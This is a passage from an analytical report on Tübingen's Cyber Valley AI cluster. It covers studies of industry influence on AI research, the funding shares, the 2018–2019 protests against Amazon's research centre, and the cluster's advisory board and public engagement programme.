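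Cyber Valley names 20 scientists beside its Research Fund projects. Eleven now work at universities or research institutes elsewhere, from Göttingen to Los Angeles. Seven still have a position in Tübingen or Stuttgart, and two of those seven also list a company. The remaining two scientists list only a company. None of the 20 lists a post at a founding company. The group is small and some of the original posts were temporary by design, so these numbers are not enough to judge Cyber Valley's success. They do suggest that the main competitors for these scientists have been other universities rather than the founding companies.

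The founders' argument is strongest for scientists who would otherwise leave. It is a weaker defence of company seats on a funding board or unpublished contract terms, because few researchers would choose Tübingen because of them. Cyber Valley could allow part-time company work and still publish who works for which company, for how many hours, and who makes decisions when that company also funds the researcher's department.

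### Studies of industry influence

The best-known studies on this question cover the period before large language models became a mass product. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) examined researchers' moves from universities to companies. They collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and used the listed affiliations to reconstruct the authors' careers. Most of the 1.17 million author names appeared only once, so they concentrated on researchers whose work they could follow for at least five years.

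One study found a growing net flow of AI researchers from academia into industry, particularly from elite institutions to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. About 10% of the researchers in its career analysis moved. Those who worked on deep learning, or whose papers had more impact, were more likely to move.

To estimate how the moves affected research, Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each person who left with a similar one who stayed, by field, publications, citations and gender, and compared how the two groups' citations changed. Those who joined companies gained influence at first, but the gain shrank the longer they worked there. The researchers interpret this as knowledge passing from public into private hands. Matching could not rule out other differences between the groups, such as a greater interest in products or money, and the team had no data on salaries.

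In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used software to sort the papers on a large preprint server by subject. They then measured how varied the subjects were and how company research differed from university research. They found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing. Papers with company involvement covered a narrower range of subjects than academic papers and had more influence, as measured by citations and collaborations.

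Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, social and ethical questions, and uses such as health. This pattern does not prove that companies caused research to narrow, because deep learning was also working better than its rivals and academics had good reasons of their own to adopt it.

More recent figures show a much greater imbalance in research that depends on computing power. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry, compared with 60% the year before. American institutions produced 40 of these models and European ones three. Companies had come to dominate the research that needs the most expensive equipment, but universities remained the leading source of highly cited papers.

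Both older studies drew on papers from around the world, but American companies dominate their findings. Neither study measured Cyber Valley separately, and Cyber Valley's partners are mostly carmakers and suppliers, which may behave differently from Google. The findings apply best to Amazon, but even there, Jurowetzki and colleagues' method could easily miss the most important ties in Tübingen. A director who works part-time for Amazon but signs his papers only with his Max Planck affiliation would appear in their data as someone who never moved to industry.

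### Public money and independence

The companies' small share of Cyber Valley's funding is weak evidence that its research is independent. They contributed €7.5 million, less than 2% of the state's €433 million, but most of the state money went into buildings, which have little effect on what researchers study.

Company money mattered far more to the new research groups than to Cyber Valley as a whole. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg lists about €12 million of state money for the groups, most of it running until 2030. The companies contributed €7.5 million, almost 40% of the two sums combined. Their true share is lower, because foundations and the Max Planck Society also contributed.

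A company can also influence research without paying for it. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at Amazon may choose a topic that Amazon's teams find useful. When Black welcomed the Science Hub, he told Amazon Science that it would preserve Max Planck's independence while exposing researchers to "complex real-world problems at Amazon scale". This appeals to scientists because no university has records of millions of purchases, but it also means that Amazon controls a resource they cannot easily get elsewhere. Jurowetzki and colleagues likewise argue that computing power draws academics into industry because most universities cannot offer enough of it.

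Public money can weaken these other forms of influence if it pays for a public computing centre, which gives researchers an alternative to a company's machines, or for permanent posts, which make a job offer from Amazon easier to refuse. Spending on a new building has neither effect. The share of public funding therefore shows who could close Cyber Valley down, but it is poor evidence of how freely its scientists choose their questions. The lists of topics and authors suggest that the companies that paid into the Research Fund did little to steer the research directly. Assessing Amazon's other ties would require employment contracts and the terms of the Science Hub, which the partners have not announced.

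## The Tübingen protests and the lessons drawn from them

### From the first rally to Amazon's arrival

The protests against Cyber Valley began on 6 July 2018, when a loose alliance of activists held a rally in Tübingen against what they called the sell-out of the city, the university and knowledge. In their call for the rally, published in Junge Welt's *Dokumentiert* (2018), they wrote that the state, industry, the universities and the Max Planck Society had created Cyber Valley without any public discussion, and that its research would mainly help surveillance and the military. They also blamed the construction of institutes and expensive flats for rising prices in the town.

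Until then, few residents knew much about the project, according to Marischka and Wetzel's *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, which is sympathetic to the protesters. Soon after the rally, the alliance interrupted an event where the mayor, Boris Palmer, and Bernhard Schölkopf of MPI-IS were presenting Cyber Valley with no critic on the panel. The heckling led to the first loud argument between the planners and their opponents.

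On 29 November 2018 about 200 people marched through Tübingen. Afterwards, students occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, the university's central lecture building, and used it for talks, workshops and debates. They stayed until shortly before Christmas, according to Marischka and Wetzel, although Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) dates the end of the occupation to early December. Protesters also disrupted the rector's re-election and planted trees on the plot meant for Amazon. The university's leaders then agreed to a public debate, and the rector and two computer science professors debated the alliance in a packed hall.

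Amazon had announced its Tübingen research centre in 2017, but it still needed the city-owned land. The council's agenda for December 2018 included an extension of Amazon's option on the plot (Stadt Tübingen, 2018). The activists could still hope to stop this decision, so in 2019 they focused on it with a campaign called "Amazon is not a good neighbour!". Some local shopkeepers also put up posters against the company.

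The council voted on 14 November 2019, according to the cultural researchers Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik (2023) in *Verkübelt und verkabelt*. In his New Year's speech two months later, Mayor Boris Palmer said that 22 of the 41 people entitled to vote had been in favour, one more than an absolute majority, and that most party groups had split (Palmer (2020), *Neujahrsrede von Oberbürgermeister Boris Palmer*). He added that the city had never before needed police protection for a vote.

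*(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen* (2021), published by the German pacifist organisation DFG-VK, gives the activists' version of that evening. Some protesters sang a song written for the occasion, and others stood with a banner between the mayor and the councillors. One man read aloud a passage in a German army paper describing civilian research results as a key to affordable military AI. Police removed him and the group with the banner. Three activists later received penalty orders for trespass. One contested his in court, and the judge fined him €1,500 in December 2020.

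Two weeks after the council's vote, Amazon (2019) announced that a developer, rather than Amazon itself, would buy the plot, construct the building and lease it to Amazon. The company promised a café, an event space and shared desks that the public could use, and praised Tübingen's "lively and reflective debate culture". Amazon expected the building to be ready by 2021, but the centre opened in February 2023.

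By then little of the protest remained. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik attribute this largely to the vote, which had left the protesters without a concrete goal, and to the coronavirus lockdown. The alliance held another rally outside the town hall in March 2021, but it had no pending decision to oppose.

### What the students wanted

When the students joined, the protest widened from the future of the town to the running of the university. The occupiers published a list of demands on 1 December 2018. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, they wanted to take part in the university's decisions "instead of just being informed". They also wanted better basic funding, a strong civil clause (a commitment to research for peaceful purposes only) and more openness about externally funded research.

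The demands for funding and openness complement each other. A university with enough permanent funding depends less on companies, and when it does work with them, open contracts let others check the terms. DFG-VK complained in 2021 that the Cyber Valley contracts were still secret, despite announcements to the contrary. The European Students' Union's *BM75* (2018), a resolution passed a week into the occupation, supported the students' position on public funding and also called for affordable housing and free student grants.

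The University of Tübingen already had a civil clause, but it did not cover the neighbouring technology park, where MPI-IS is based and where Amazon planned to build. From February 2019 the alliance therefore demanded that the clause apply to the whole park. DFG-VK concedes that nobody in Cyber Valley builds rifles or tanks, but it is concerned about machine vision, which self-driving cars need to recognise their surroundings and military drones can use in the same way. It also points to a joint research project between Cyber Valley scientists and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

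The IARPA project is evidence that some scientists were willing to work with intelligence agencies. It does not show that research from Tübingen has ended up in a weapon, and DFG-VK admits that proof of this would come only when it was too late. The risk of finding out too late is a reasonable argument for setting a rule in advance. But the same argument applies to nearly all research on computer vision, so a civil clause would have to specify which uses, clients or contracts it excludes.

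### Amazon, Bosch and the interests of industry

The most detailed criticism came from Christoph Marischka, a political scientist active in the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist group that took part in the protests. In his book *Cyber Valley – Unfall des Wissens* (2020), he argues that public institutions in Tübingen were already advancing the interests of companies, regardless of any money they received.

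Marischka starts from Nick Srnicek's theory of platform capitalism, in which a platform is a digital service that connects groups such as buyers and sellers and can record what they do. A platform becomes more attractive as more people use it, and its owner gains by collecting more data and making more industries depend on it. Marischka's example is Amazon's cloud business. Germany's federal police stored recordings from officers' body cameras there and said no other provider qualified. When the Max Planck Society, the university's rector and individual scientists promote big data as a research method, or praise machine learning for medicine, care and farming, they help create the demand that such companies profit from.

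This argument is hard to test. A hospital doctor may want machine learning because it finds tumours, and does not become a cloud company's representative just because the company also benefits. Marischka describes a real overlap of interests, but to support his argument he would need cases in which an institution put a company's interests ahead of its own duties.

The campaign over Amazon's site is a more concrete case, though not quite of that kind. Before the vote, the university's rector, Bernd Engler, publicly urged the councillors to approve the site. In Universität Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019), he warned that a refusal would send a devastating signal to AI researchers far beyond Germany, and he asked the council to leave Amazon's wages and taxes out of the decision. The head of a public university was lobbying elected politicians on behalf of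 a company's building project. But Engler had his own reasons, and the university did not need to be paid to take Amazon's side. It was competing for some of up to 30 internationally advertised Humboldt professorships and believed that Amazon made Tübingen more visible. Studies that track researchers' careers and citations would not detect this kind of support.

Marischka and Wetzel trace the shared outlook further back, to management consultancies. They compare Cyber Valley with a 2016 brochure in which Roland Berger advised Vienna to involve large companies, build a central start-up campus, create a "new political mindset", encourage young scientists to found companies and mobilise idle capital. Cyber Valley has much in common with this list, but that does not prove its planners copied it, because governments everywhere were trying to imitate Silicon Valley at the time.

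Marischka also criticised his own side. He writes that part of the resistance came from personal outrage at the surveillance Amazon stands for, while people still saw Bosch as the friendly family firm next door. Yet Bosch supplies a good part of the sensors that surveillance requires. He adds that scientists who promote self-driving cars are carrying out the business strategies of Daimler, Porsche and Bosch. In his view, anger at Amazon draws attention away from this.

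Palmer noticed the same imbalance but drew the opposite conclusion. Bosch was planning a research centre in Tübingen with 700 jobs, seven times as many as Amazon, and the plan had attracted little criticism. He took this to mean that the town was divided over Amazon itself rather than over AI research, housing or traffic. The two men disagree about whether the lack of criticism meant that residents consented to the Bosch centre. Residents may have considered it and found it acceptable, or they may have trusted the company's name and never looked closely.

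Bosch also faced some opposition. In October 2019 the Left party's group on the council proposed conditions for giving the company land. The city would lease the plot instead of selling it, apply a civil clause, require Bosch to pay union-agreed wages and reserve half of the flats for people entitled to subsidised housing. Palmer replied that these conditions would end the project immediately. Marischka and Wetzel report that the editor of the local newspaper accused the Left of a scorched-earth strategy.

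The proposal relied on land, the one thing Cyber Valley's companies needed from the city. A council cannot rewrite tax law or tell a Max Planck director what to study, but it can attach conditions to its land. A civil clause in a lease could have bound a company that the university's rules did not cover. However, the clause risked driving Bosch elsewhere, and most councillors were unwilling to take that risk with either Bosch or Amazon.

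Palmer defended the Amazon decision on similar grounds. He accepted the complaints about the company's taxes, working conditions and market power, but argued that turning it away would change none of them and would harm Cyber Valley. He also acknowledged that the decision was unpopular, citing a poll by the newspaper Reutlinger Generalanzeiger in which 74% rejected Amazon as a bad fit for Tübingen. Palmer does not say how the paper found its respondents, so this figure may overstate the opposition. Still, he called the rift between residents and their representatives a possible danger to democracy. The council had the authority to decide, but its close vote is poor evidence of broad public consent.

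### How insiders remember it

Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning in Tübingen, came to give a lecture in the Kupferbau in 2018 and found the building occupied. He didn't immediately realise that the banners had something to do with him. He invited the protesters to speak to his students during the lecture. In Cyber Valley's anniversary text, he says that people in the town could not have understood what was happening on the AI campus: "We had never made an effort to tell them." The researchers had thought their work was a niche that would interest nobody else.

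Hennig is frank about this failure. He also says the protests made many previously indifferent computer science students more engaged, which the protesters probably did not intend. These students were caught between students from other faculties and their own professors, and had to take sides. Hennig concludes that explaining oneself in public is painful but worthwhile. However, explanations provide only information, and the occupiers had asked for a share in decisions because information was not enough for them.

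Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the university and spokesperson of the Public Advisory Board, remembers the occupation as polite and cooperative. The students moved their sleeping bags aside so she could hold an event on discrimination by algorithms. In her opinion, they "did not formulate any concrete demands" but expressed general worries about AI.

The list of 1 December 2018 contradicts her, as does her own account, which gives "Amazon not in Tübingen!" as the main demand. She may mean that the students asked for nothing the university could easily grant, since she adds that there were no concrete problems it could easily have solved. This is partly true. The university could not raise its own basic funding or stop the city from selling land, but it could have published more about its outside funding and given students a greater say in its decisions. This matters for judging what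 came next, because talking is an incomplete response to a list of demands, though it is a good way to address general worries.

### What the protests changed

Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik write that only a fairly small group of residents actively protested, but that this group made Cyber Valley a public issue and influenced its structures and internal discussions. They therefore regard the protest as an essential part of how Cyber Valley developed. They also had the impression that quite a few other residents sympathised with it.

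Their findings come from research for *Cyber and the City*, an exhibition at Tübingen's city museum from February 2023 to January 2024. Twelve cultural studies students and 20 machine learning students developed it with the museum over three semesters. This gave the researchers good access to both camps, but they did not set out to measure the protest's effect and do not compare Tübingen with a town without protests.

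Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik also conclude that new alliances have blurred the boundaries between public and private interests, and between basic and commissioned research. Professors with posts at Amazon are an example. They see a benefit in this too, because ideas move more easily into companies. They object instead to the political message that AI is the region's future whether its people want it or not, which leaves residents little to decide.

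In July 2023 Schaffarczik, who was writing his doctoral thesis on how people in Tübingen negotiate the place of AI in their town, discussed the visible changes there with Patrick Klügel, who had run Cyber Valley's public dialogue until 2022 (Stadt Tübingen's *Podiumsgespräch* (2023)). In July 2026 he gave a public lecture on the history of the Cyber Valley site. Universität Tübingen's *Hightech in Höhenlage* (2026) lists the venue as the Kupferbau, the building the students had occupied.

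Cyber Valley now presents the protests as a milestone and says that it launched several initiatives in response, including the Public Advisory Board, the museum exhibition and a citizens' council on AI. This gives Cyber Valley too much credit, because some of the response came from politicians and scholars outside its management. Thiemeyer, who led the exhibition project, says that he and his colleagues made the exhibition because of the protests. According to his article with Schaffarczik, the Green group on the city council had helped to initiate the board.

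### The Public Advisory Board

The Public Advisory Board is the clearest institutional result of the protests. It could make recommendations on Research Fund proposals but not reject them. Ammicht Quinn says its members wanted to make digital research more interdisciplinary, for instance by pointing out where a project needed knowledge from another field, and expressly did not see themselves as a moral control body.

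A recommendation of this kind can improve a project. If a team wants to build flying robots that observe wild animals, an outsider might ask what happens when the cameras film people, and the team can change its design before spending any money. The board could raise such questions in time because it saw proposals before the funding decision. Judging how much difference it made would require comparing the proposals before and after its comments.

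The board's main weakness was that it had no access to the participating companies' research. Its members could question a university group that applied to the Research Fund, but not the laboratory that Amazon was about to open nearby, even though the board had been created in response to a protest directed mainly at Amazon. Some Green councillors raised this problem when they debated the Amazon sale, although their group had helped to set up the board.

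The board still exists, but its present role is unclear. In 2026 Cyber Valley describes it as an independent committee that critically questions the ethical and social implications of research projects. But Ammicht Quinn calls reviewing proposals one of its "initial responsibilities", and the Research Fund's last projects end this year. Without new proposals to review, the board loses its best chance to influence research before it starts. Its small budget would not pay for much independent investigation.

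### Public engagement and the citizens' council

Cyber Valley began a larger programme of public engagement in March 2021, with an annual budget in the low six figures. Its two managers, Beiter and Klügel, describe the plan in *Auf dem Weg zu einer sozial reflektierten KI-Forschung*. Scientists and residents would first listen to each other, then design activities together, deliberate in more depth and eventually work on joint research projects. The stated goals included helping researchers think about the consequences of their work and giving the public enough scientific understanding for "informed trust".

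The managers first surveyed the scientists about whom they wanted to meet and which formats they liked. About 170 took part, and 88 of them completed the questionnaire. This was a practical way to find volunteers, but researchers' preferences shaped the programme before residents had been asked for theirs. A focus group of seven residents then discussed which subjects science and society needed to talk about. They were most interested in ethics, the aims of the research and its social consequences.

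The early results were mixed.

| Activity | Plan for 2021 | Result when Beiter and Klügel wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly question time with two researchers | 30 visitors each time | 55 visitors at the first two sessions |
| Workshops to plan an AI workshop space for young people | Two with 30 participants each | More than 60 at the first |
| Researchers visiting residents at home to listen to them | 12 interviews | One request |

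The workshop space is the best example of public influence. Young people could say what they wanted from the rooms and the programme, and by July 2023 the space was hosting public events. The home visits were the boldest idea, because scientists would have listened to residents in a setting the residents chose. Beiter and Klügel suspect that the pandemic kept people from signing up.

All of these targets measure the number of participants, not whether talking to residents led a scientist to change a research question, a team to drop a project or an institute to publish a contract. Joint research projects would have come closest to giving the public influence over the research itself, but they were planned for the last stage. In the meantime, residents had more influence over the discussion of AI than over the laboratories' work.

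That does not make the programme an advertising campaign. Beiter and Klügel insisted that public engagement was different from ordinary corporate communication, and they invited critics who had concrete proposals for regulation. "Informed trust" is also a better aim than the "acceptance" in Cyber Valley's mission, because well-informed people may have good reason to trust one project and not another. But the programme gave participants no way to require changes to the research.

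A citizens' council could go further. Such councils usually consist of residents chosen by lot who hear from experts and agree on recommendations. Cyber Valley lists its AI citizens' council among the consequences of the occupation, but its anniversary text mentions no recommendation from the council and no decision that changed because of one. For the council to have real influence, its members would need to be free to choose questions such as company contracts or military uses, and the state or the institutes would have to respond publicly to each recommendation and explain any rejections.
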